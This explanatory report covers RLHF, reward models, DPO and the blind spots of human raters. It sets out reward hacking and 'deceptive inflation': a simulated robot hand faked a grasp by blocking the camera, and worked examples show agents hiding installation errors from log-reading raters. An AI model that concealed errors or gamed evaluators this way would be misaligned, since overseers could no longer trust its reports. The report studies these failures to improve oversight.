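# Training AI on Human Judgement: What Raters Can and Cannot Tell Apart

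## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. A person picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Most well-known chatbots were trained with some version of RLHF. The method can reward or punish only the differences that the people judging can detect. If two answers look equally good to them and one is wrong, their choices will not train the model to avoid the wrong one. If wrong answers tend to look better, training will favour them, even where a checking program, a statistical test or a tool for inspecting the model's internals would have shown the fault.

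OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a blog post on a paper of the same name, also describes the case. The object was a ball, and the human evaluators saw the scene from a single angle, so they could not tell whether the ball was in the hand or behind it. They rewarded clips in which the robot seemed to hold the ball, and so unintentionally rewarded some in which it did not.

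OpenAI's researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth, without changing the learning algorithm. The same post reports that the method succeeded in teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time. A scoring rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. A backflip is easier to judge from a short clip than a grasp seen from one side.

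### From comparisons to scores

In this report, a *rater* is a person who judges outputs for training or evaluation. An *observer* is anyone or anything that examines a model or its outputs and returns a verdict, such as a rater or a checking program. *True quality* is how good an output is by the intended standard, and *apparent quality* is how good it looks to a given observer. An observer has a *blind spot* where it does not detect a difference in true quality under its working conditions.

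Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in November 2026) describes the standard recipe for language models. Engineers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human comparisons of its answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the usual reference point, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the second model and another 31,000 prompts for the final round of training on the first.

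Each comparison captures little information. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and says which is better. Some interfaces also let the rater record how much better it is, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but training reduced each response to a choice of one answer over the other. As Lambert points out, the winning answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes in full the 2017 work behind the robot examples. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to respond.

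People cannot judge every output that a model produces during training, so a *reward model* stands in for them. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. Engineers fit the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

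The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95.

Suppose that 100 raters compare two answers to a medical question, and none of them notices that one answer misstates a dose. The answers look equally good to them, so their choices split roughly 50 to 50 and carry no information about the dose. The reward model is fitted by minimising a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores the two answers equally, the penalty averages 0.69. If it scores the correct answer one point higher, the penalty is 0.31 for the 50 raters who chose that answer and 1.31 for the 50 who did not, an average of 0.81. Fitting therefore pushes the two scores back together.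 Even a reward model that could detect the wrong dose would predict these raters' choices worse if it used that information.

If a wrong answer reads a little more smoothly than the right one, by one point of apparent quality, raters will pick it 73% of the time. The reward model will then learn to score it higher.

People who design these systems expect raters to make errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95 however large the gap. They also let raters mark two clips as equally good, and counted this as half a vote for each. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but errors from a shared blind spot persist because the raters all miss the same thing each time.

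### From scores to a trained model

In the last step the model in training, called the *policy*, produces answers to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. With nothing to hold it back, the policy tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score highly. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy maximises

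average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. He also derives the exact solution to the problem, a policy in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

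With β = 0.5, if answer A scores one point above answer B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4. If the two score the same, the odds stay as they were in the starting model, even if one answer has a fault that raters missed. The penalty thus limits how far the policy can move towards answers that are scored too high, but it also preserves the starting model's undetected faults. Real training only approximates this solution. An update that makes one kind of answer likelier also affects others, so a property that no rater can see may still become more or less common.

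Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It takes the formula for the ideal policy, solves it for the score, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The score of an answer becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the starting model's. Training then directly widens the gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. This is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning, though it performed slightly worse in several comparisons that Lambert reviews. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and does not generate new ones to score during training, so the policy has less opportunity to search for answers that exploit the scorer. But DPO and RLHF, together called *preference optimisation*, use the same formula for raters' choices, so an even split between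 two answers is equally uninformative in both.

### Three standards that are easy to confuse

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward that discussions of RLHF often treat as one. The oracle reward is what the developers actually want, such as a working program or a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes experts, often several, with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is the judgement of individual raters with limited time. The proxy human reward is the reward model's score during training. Because the reward model is trained on raters' choices, it inherits their weaknesses.

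The robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters judged whether a clip seemed to show this, and the reward model predicted which clips the raters would prefer. The reward function that Christiano and colleagues describe took the robot's observations and actions as input, while the raters saw only a video. The reward model may well have had enough information to tell a real grasp from a fake one, but the raters' choices did not train it to use that information.

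The remedy depends on whether the error comes from the reward model or the raters. Sometimes the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgements, and the policy exploits the mistake, for instance by repeating rare word fragments that happen to raise the score. A person would reject such text at a glance, so more comparisons or a better reward model will help. When the raters themselves misjudge, more comparisons of the same kind only train the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more accurately.

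One standard check can miss faults that raters cannot see. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, Anthropic researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This is good evidence that a policy can overfit the quirks of one reward model. But both halves came from the same body of human judgements, so neither reward model would have detected a fault that those raters could not see.

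### Paid raters and ordinary users

Human feedback can come from paid raters or from ordinary users. Most published accounts of RLHF describe paid raters, whom AI companies usually hire through specialist vendors. These raters follow long written instructions, compare answers in pairs, and deliver their judgements in batches. The example contract in Lambert runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Ordinary users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or occasionally choose between two answers. Some companies train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula, which models comparisons, does not apply to it directly. Researchers have developed separate training methods for such ratings.

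Paid raters and users are also likely to have different blind spots. A paid rater has guidelines but is often judging an answer to somebody else's question. A user knows what the question was for and may have tried the answer out, but has no guidelines and may click on a first impression. Users also may not see what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can read web pages that the user never sees. The user still rates the reply, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that rating. A weakness measured in paid raters is therefore only indirect evidence about users. According to Lambert, it is still an open question whether preferences gathered in a professional setting match those of the people who later use the model.

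Much preference data now comes from AI models rather than from either group. As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human data "high-noise and low-bias" and AI judgements the reverse. "Low" can only be relative, because blind spots are a form of bias and the same book lists habits that human comparisons pass on to models, including a preference for longer answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user.

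RLHF is now only part of this late phase of training. A growing share of computing power goes into reinforcement learning in which a program scores the answer, mainly in mathematics and coding. Limits on human judgement matter most for tone, advice, explanation, and any factual or technical question that no program checks.

### The claim in three parts

The claim about undetected differences contains three statements, and each could hold without the others.

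Within a single pair of answers, a difference that raters cannot see creates no training pressure. This follows almost directly from the 50-to-50 split in their judgements. Across many pairs, though, training can still improve a quality that raters cannot see. If answers that look careful usually are careful, rewarding the appearance of care will also make answers more careful, even though no rater checked whether they were.

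Hidden properties may get worse, but a blind spot alone is not enough to cause this. Some way of looking better must also lower true quality, and training has to lead to it, as it did with the robot hand. Lang and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain assumptions about raters with a partial view, and Wen and colleagues tested for it with human evaluators working under time limits. How often it happens in ordinary training is an empirical question, and the most contested of the three.

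A second observer could catch the difference, and for the robot, another camera would probably have been enough. For language models, the main candidates for this role are automated verifiers and probes. An automated verifier is a program that checks an output against a fixed standard, such as a proof checker or a suite of tests that runs a piece of code on known inputs. It can miss errors that the standard doesn't cover. Lambert gives an example with three tests of a function for computing Fibonacci numbers, and a function that had merely stored those three answers would pass them all. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether the model treats a statement as true, from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Because a probe does not rely on the output alone, it might detect a difference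 that no reader of the text could see, if the activations carry a trace of it and the probe's training examples resemble the case at hand.

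## Theory of training: what happens to qualities raters cannot see

Preference optimisation may improve a quality that raters cannot see, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The outcome depends on whether the answers that look better to raters also tend to have more of that quality.

The formula for the ideal trained policy shows how this works. Suppose that half of a model's answers look careful and half look hasty. Raters never check whether an answer is correct, and the reward model learns to score the careful-looking answers one point higher. With a penalty strength of β = 0.5, training then raises their share from 50% to 88%. The effect on accuracy depends on how often each kind of answer was correct to begin with:

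| Correct among careful-looking answers | Correct among hasty-looking answers | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

The raters make the same choices in every row, so nobody could tell from the preference data alone which row applies. Training at first raises the average level of a hidden quality if its covariance with the score, measured over the starting model's own answers, is positive, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. If the quality and the score are statistically independent, the average does not change under this formula, however small β is. For example, a model that misquotes its sources in 10% of answers will keep doing so in about 10% if misquoting is unrelated to how good an answer looks and updates to other behaviours do not also affect it.

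### When visible and hidden quality compete

Sometimes a model can improve one quality only by making another worse. A short answer cannot both explain a treatment simply and list every exception, and a coding agent that uses most of its steps on a neat interface has fewer left for testing.

Suppose that a model has one unit of effort. A share *a* goes to visible quality, which reaches √a, and the rest goes to hidden quality, which reaches √(1−a). The square roots stand for diminishing returns. True quality is the sum of the two, and it peaks at a = 0.5, where it comes to 1.41. Now suppose that a rater sees only the visible part and assumes that the hidden part stays at 0.71. This rater's estimate, √a + 0.71, keeps rising until all the effort goes into what the rater can see:

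| Effort on visible quality (a) | Visible quality | Hidden quality | True quality | Apparent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

Most of the loss in true quality comes late. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers true quality by only 0.07, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers true quality by 0.26 and adds just 0.05 to apparent quality. The starting point also matters. A model that starts at a = 0.2, with sound but badly presented answers, has a true quality of 1.34. Training on this rater's choices would first raise that to 1.41, then lower it once a passed 0.5.

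The loss occurs because the rater keeps the same belief about the hidden quality while training changes the model. A limited view is not enough to cause it, since a rater who knew about the trade-off could infer the hidden quality from the visible quality and would prefer a = 0.5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Raters who cannot see some attributes can produce such an objective without anyone intending it. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent the person from having more of them all, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. If the machine optimises its objective fully and settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest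 level.

That may be tolerable, as in the effort example, where the lowest level is zero and true quality never drops below 1.00. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to prove that there is no limit to how much worse off the person can end up. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns, together with some technical restrictions, satisfy the first condition.

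The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, a limit similar to the one in the effort example, where the squares of visible and hidden quality add up to 1. As the system optimizes its objective, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. Utility eventually declines this way whichever two attributes the designers include. An even split would give each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. If the two omitted attributes drop to zero and the other two share the resources equally, the total is 14.1.

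Full optimisation is a strong assumption, because a trained model also keeps habits from earlier training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards the parts of a job that an employer can measure. It allows for the model's earlier habits with a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, which sets how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour. The remaining 1−λ reflects goals that the model already follows without the evaluation. In the effort example, true quality falls by 5% when λ = 0.5 (which gives a = 0.8) and by 23% when λ = 0.9.

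Wang and Huang prove that, for any λ between 0 and 1, a quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it would in the ideal allocation, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal. They conclude that reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended quality, is a structural feature of training rather than a correctable bug. But the proof compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. If a more capable model has four units of effort and puts 20% of them into hidden quality, it reaches √0.8, or about 0.89, which is better than the original 0.71 even though hidden quality still gets less than its ideal share of effort. The theorem therefore allows hidden qualities to improve from one generation of models to the next.

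The same paper argues that each tool a model uses adds a quality to check, and that each pair of tools may add another, since the model has to pass results correctly from one to the other. If every pair matters, 10 tools add at least 55 qualities and 20 tools add at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that anyone checks will shrink. However, this count weights every interaction equally, and many may hardly matter in practice.

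### When hidden quality improves with visible quality

In many tasks, the same work improves both the qualities raters can see and those they cannot. A model that works through a problem properly is more likely to give a coherent and correct answer, so raters who can judge only coherence will still reward proper working. Wang and Huang accept that unevaluated qualities can "free-ride" on effort in this way. They say this weakens the distortion without removing it, but their proof assumes that each quality depends only on its own separate effort.

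Faking can also be harder than doing the task. A convincing wrong answer needs an error that the rater will miss, and the rest of the answer has to be consistent with it. When a model can get the answer right, that will often be the easier way to a high score. This argument holds even if raters aren't good judges, as long as the better-looking answers among those the model produces are more often the better ones, as in the last row of the accuracy table. Training may have worked this way in a rerun of one of the best-known experiments on misleading answers, where accuracy rose.

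Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formalise this argument. They call the objective used in training a proxy, and require it to correlate with the true objective over the situations and actions that a starting policy produces. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising such a proxy, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, guarantees a minimum improvement in the true objective. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

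The KL penalty in RLHF serves a similar purpose, and the theorem partly explains why it works. But the theorem's guarantee uses a different measure of distance, which compares the situations two policies reach as well as the actions they take.

The guarantee holds only near the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose control and RLHF, and in all four the proxy correlated with the true objective at the start. Optimising the proxy with their penalty improved the true objective, but without the penalty the correlation broke down and the true objective fell below its starting level. Something similar could happen to the careful-looking answers. Once nearly all answers look careful, a model can raise its score only by making them look even more careful, perhaps in ways unrelated to correctness.

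How far training can safely go also depends on how common very large errors in the score are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if such errors are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are less rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models tested in the paper were consistent with the first case, which counts in favour of the optimistic view, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may not be.

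Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, even in the model of omitted attributes, progress on the objective is progress overall if the objective covers the attributes that matter most at the margin, and the machine wastes nothing and stays close to the initial state. The omitted attributes stay the same or decline, but gains elsewhere outweigh any loss.

### What raters believe about the part they cannot see

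Lang and colleagues model the rater's beliefs about hidden quality, which were assumed in the effort example. In their model, an AI system's actions produce a sequence of events with a true return, G. The rater sees only an observation of these events, such as a log file, and uses it to form a belief about what happened, expressed as a probability for each possible sequence. The rater then judges the observation by its average return under that belief. This average is the apparent return, G_obs.

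The raters' choices follow the same Bradley-Terry formula as before, with G_obs in place of G. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, and the developers have unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns G_obs and selects the policy with the highest average of it. DPO leads to the same result. Lang and colleagues write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average return as it looks. The two are related by

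J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

where overestimation is the amount by which the rater values a sequence too highly, and underestimation the amount by which the rater values it too little.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases average overestimation and also looks better to the rater.
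- A policy shows *overjustification* if it reduces average underestimation but has a lower true return.

The definition of deceptive inflation concerns only the rater's errors and the training objective, so it does not require an intention to deceive. In the effort example, the move from a = 0.5 to a = 1 is deceptive inflation. Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going through last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

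Their main theorem is that if the truly best policy does not also look best, the policy selected for looking best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one. This follows from the equation above because the selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the difference has to come from more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the relation as an inequality in which the extra misjudgement in favour of the selected policy must be at least as large as its loss in true return. In the effort example, the extra misjudgement is 0.71 and the loss is 0.41.

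The theorem classifies failures, but to find out whether they will occur, one has to look at a particular task and rater.

### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues work through two small examples. In one, an AI agent installs Nvidia graphics drivers and can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA as well is worth 11 in total. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the agent hid it, because the user also minds the concealment.

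If a log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error. A rater who finds these equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding the error therefore benefits the agent even when the rater is suspicious, unless the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an attempt with normal logging earns 3.5 on average, and an attempt with hidden errors earns 3.0. The undecided rater values the attempt with hidden errors at 4.5, so RLHF selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

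Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that a bare log conceals a failure values it at −4.4, while an attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation, because the rater scores a visible failure above a bare log, even when the log is bare only because the agent stopped. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

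In the other example, the AI installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. With a verbose setting, it prints a long confirmation that the rater would rather not read. A quiet success is worth 6 points, a verbose success 5, a visible failure 0, and stopping after Python 1. If the installation works half the time, the quiet attempt has the highest average score, 3.0.

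The quiet attempt never looks best, though, because stopping after Python produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible error. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values that log at 5.5, so the agent learns to skip NumPy and earns 1 point. A rater who is only 10% sure values it at 1.5, so the verbose attempt scores higher, at 2.5. The agent switches from the verbose attempt to skipping NumPy when the rater is more than 30% sure. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents while varying the penalties and the rater's beliefs. The agents' behaviour matched the calculated thresholds throughout the CUDA example and in all but four of the NumPy cases.

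### Correcting for the rater's limited view

Ordinary RLHF treats a rater's judgement of the log as a judgement of what really happened. Developers could interpret these judgements better if they knew what raters believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand. If developers know that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of holding the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

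Even a perfect model of the rater may not be enough. Let B be a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events. Multiplying B by the returns gives the value that the rater attaches to each observation. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all these values as they were. Let Γ be the operation that adds up the rewards for individual states into returns for whole sequences. Its image, im Γ, contains every set of returns that some assignment of rewards could produce. The overlap of the two,

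ker B ∩ im Γ

is what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. It contains the changes to the goal that are possible in principle but that would not alter a single choice by the rater. The choices determine the true returns, up to a constant, only if the overlap contains nothing except zero.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two settings are equally likely. If we add 100 points to the reward for success with errors discarded and subtract 100 from the reward for success with normal logging, the average stays at 11 and the rater's choices do not change. A system that learned these altered rewards would hide errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because other logs show the value of stopping after Python, and the value of a quiet success follows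 by subtraction.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the rater's limited view. They used a simulated rater with known beliefs and gave the learning system the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of event sequences.

| Task, chance of success and rater's belief | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the rater's view modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%; 50% sure that a bare log hides a failure | Install with normal log | Install with errors hidden | Install with errors hidden |
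| CUDA, 10%; 90% sure that a bare log hides a failure | Stop after drivers | Install with normal log | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50%; 90% sure that silence means success | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50%; 10% sure that silence means success | Install quietly | Install with verbose log | Install quietly |

Modelling the rater restored the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity remained. They also construct a case in which some goals that fit the rater's choices perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. But they prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal.

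This experiment tested the principle with a handful of possible events and beliefs that the experimenters had set. Nobody can write down a real rater's probabilities for every sequence of events behind a long answer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct. In their version, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough that together they cover every mix of features that can occur. They still consider an exact model of a rater's beliefs unrealistic, but suggest that large AI models might supply an approximate one. Li and colleagues say that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to the open-ended tasks that AI agents now perform.

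### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters can misjudge an output even when they see all of it, because they may also be judging what the model will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a driver who makes no mistakes. If raters prefer it because they overestimate the car's abilities, training may produce a car that takes the cliff road and falls off.

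Dandekar and colleagues model raters as comparing actions by imagining how the trained system will carry on afterwards. The ideal rater imagines the best system that training on these comparisons could produce, which may be far from perfect. The paper proves that if a rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1−γ) in value, where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point could lower the policy's value by up to 10 points, though the typical loss could be far smaller. The proof assumes noise-free preferences and a policy consistent with all of them.

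They tested the idea on a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs, using agents that made random moves at different rates. Agents that moved at random 30% or 50% of the time did best when the simulated rater assumed the correct rate, though the advantage was modest. At 30%, agents scored −3.70 points with that rater and −4.07 with one who expected no random moves. At 10%, agents did better with the rater who expected no random moves, scoring 3.11 compared with 1.47 under the rater who assumed the correct rate.

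A study tested whether such beliefs affect people's real choices. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

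The analysis counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the researchers did not train a system on the results. The study is fair evidence that beliefs about ability can shift preferences, but it does not show that the shift makes a trained system worse.

Raters may also be wrong about how an answer will affect them later. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from raters' limited view. A user can read a whole recommendation, approve of it, and regret following it a month later. Lang and colleagues' model does not cover this case, because in it the value of an interaction is fixed by the time the interaction ends.

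### Which assumptions do the work

The pessimistic results depend on a trade-off between visible and hidden quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume one, and so do Wang and Huang, but neither paper estimates how often correctness or safety competes with what raters notice. Their conclusions do not directly apply to tasks where the same effort improves both visible and hidden quality.

These failures also require raters whose beliefs lag behind the model. Lang and colleagues show that if a rater knew exactly which policy had produced an output, and reasoned perfectly, the average return the rater perceived would equal the true average. No real rater meets that standard. Still, raters who discover that a model hides errors will become more suspicious, and in the CUDA example with even odds of success, enough suspicion leads training to the best policy. The theory treats the rater's beliefs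 as fixed and does not model how quickly people learn.

The theorem of Lang and colleagues also assumes unlimited comparisons and describes the policy that looks best of all to raters. Ordinary training stops earlier, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the effort example shows only small losses. A real reward model also generalises. If raters catch arithmetic mistakes in short answers, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to the same mistakes in long answers, where raters would have missed them. Lang and colleagues leave out such generalisation when they work out what raters' choices alone can reveal. They regard their model of the rater as optimistic, since real people are less consistent, so their simplifications could understate the problem in some ways and overstate it in others.

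The size of the loss depends on numbers assumed in the theory, including the payoffs. In the software examples, the loss is 0.5 points out of a possible 3.5 for hiding errors, 0.5 out of 3.0 for the verbose log, and 2.0 out of 3.0 for skipping NumPy. The same theorem covers all three. To estimate the loss for a language model, researchers need answers whose true quality they know and raters' judgements of those answers, both before and after training.

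## Theory of evaluation: the same models can look alike to one observer and different to another

To measure a loss that raters missed, someone has to find an observer who can detect it. Computer scientists have a precise way of describing which observers could. Imagine showing an observer outputs from two models, A and B, without saying which model produced which, and asking for a yes-or-no verdict on each, such as whether the answer looks wrong. The *distinguishing advantage* is the gap between the two rates of "yes":

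advantage = | P(yes to an output from A) − P(yes to an output from B) |

An advantage of 0 means the verdicts carry no information about which model produced the output, and an advantage of 1 means they always identify it. If both models are equally likely, the best guess based on the verdicts is correct with probability (1 + advantage)/2, so an advantage of 0.10 raises accuracy from 50% to 55%.

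Two models are *indistinguishable* to a class of observers, within a small tolerance ε, if no observer in the class has an advantage above ε. The class is part of the definition, so the same two models can be indistinguishable to people who only read the answers and easy to tell apart for people who also look things up.

Suppose that model A misquotes its sources in 2% of answers and model B in 12%, but the models are otherwise the same. Raters who never open the sources flag 5% of answers from each model, so their advantage is 0 however many answers they read. A program that compares every quotation with its source flags 2% of A's answers and 12% of B's, an advantage of 0.10. If the program checks 50 answers from one model and raises an alarm if it flags three or more, its advantage rises to 0.87.

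*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of definition for language models. Its observers are programs of limited size that compare the next *k* tokens (words or parts of words) a model would write with those in its training documents.

### The origin in cryptography

The definition comes from the theory of pseudorandomness. In this theory, a source of sequences counts as random if no efficient program can distinguish its output from fair coin tosses (Goldreich, 2008, *Pseudorandom Generators*), so whether the source is random depends on the observer.

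In Goldreich's illustration, Alice tosses a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. Once the coin is in the air, its motion determines the result in principle, but Bob is still right only half the time because he cannot measure that motion. Instruments that record the motion do not help if he cannot process the readings before the coin lands. With a powerful computer connected to the instruments, he might do much better.

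Raters can fail for either of Bob's reasons. In the CUDA example, the rater lacked information because the log omitted the error message, and more time would not have helped. A rater with ten minutes to review a 2,000-line program has all the information but too little time to process it.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence. If it turns 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible sequences, so an observer who could try every seed would have an advantage of almost 1. But a good generator leaves every efficient observer with an advantage close to 0. Goldreich notes that such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, two sources can be almost as different as possible and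 still look the same to every efficient observer. Nobody designs language models to achieve this, so we can't infer from the theory how large raters' blind spots are.

### Four levels of access

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, apply the idea to programs that predict risks. Their example is a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. A medical board receives patients' files with an outcome attached to each. The outcomes are either what really happened or the results of weighted coin tosses that use the program's estimates. The program passes if, for every observer in the class,

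| P(yes to a file with its real outcome) − P(yes to a file with a simulated outcome) | ≤ ε

The board can have four levels of access to the program, each with a rough equivalent for language models:

| Level | What the medical board can use | Nearest equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Files and outcomes | A rater who reads outputs |
| Sample access | Also the program's estimate for each patient in the sample | A rater who also sees how confident the model is |
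| Oracle access | Also the program's answers about any other patient | A black-box tester, who can send any prompt but cannot look inside |
| Code access | The program's full code | Someone who can inspect the model's internals |

More access can expose a fault that the board could not detect before. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but the program estimates 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest, for reasons unrelated to anything the board can recognise in the files. Without the estimates, the board sees about half the patients survive in both the real and simulated outcomes, whichever group it examines. With the estimates, it can count how often patients rated at 90% survive and patients rated at 10% die. This happens for 50% of real outcomes and 90% of simulated ones, which gives the board an advantage of 0.40.

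A program can also pass without being right. Suppose that half the patients are certain to survive and the others are certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell from the files which are which. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival then passes, although it is wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues accept that it is possible to learn an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot expose.

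Satisfying observers who see only outcomes and estimates is fairly easy. The program's size needs to grow only in proportion to the size of the observers and to 1/ε², however complicated the real process is. Observers who can ask questions are much harder to satisfy. Under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard, passing their checks is in some cases nearly as hard as computing the truth.

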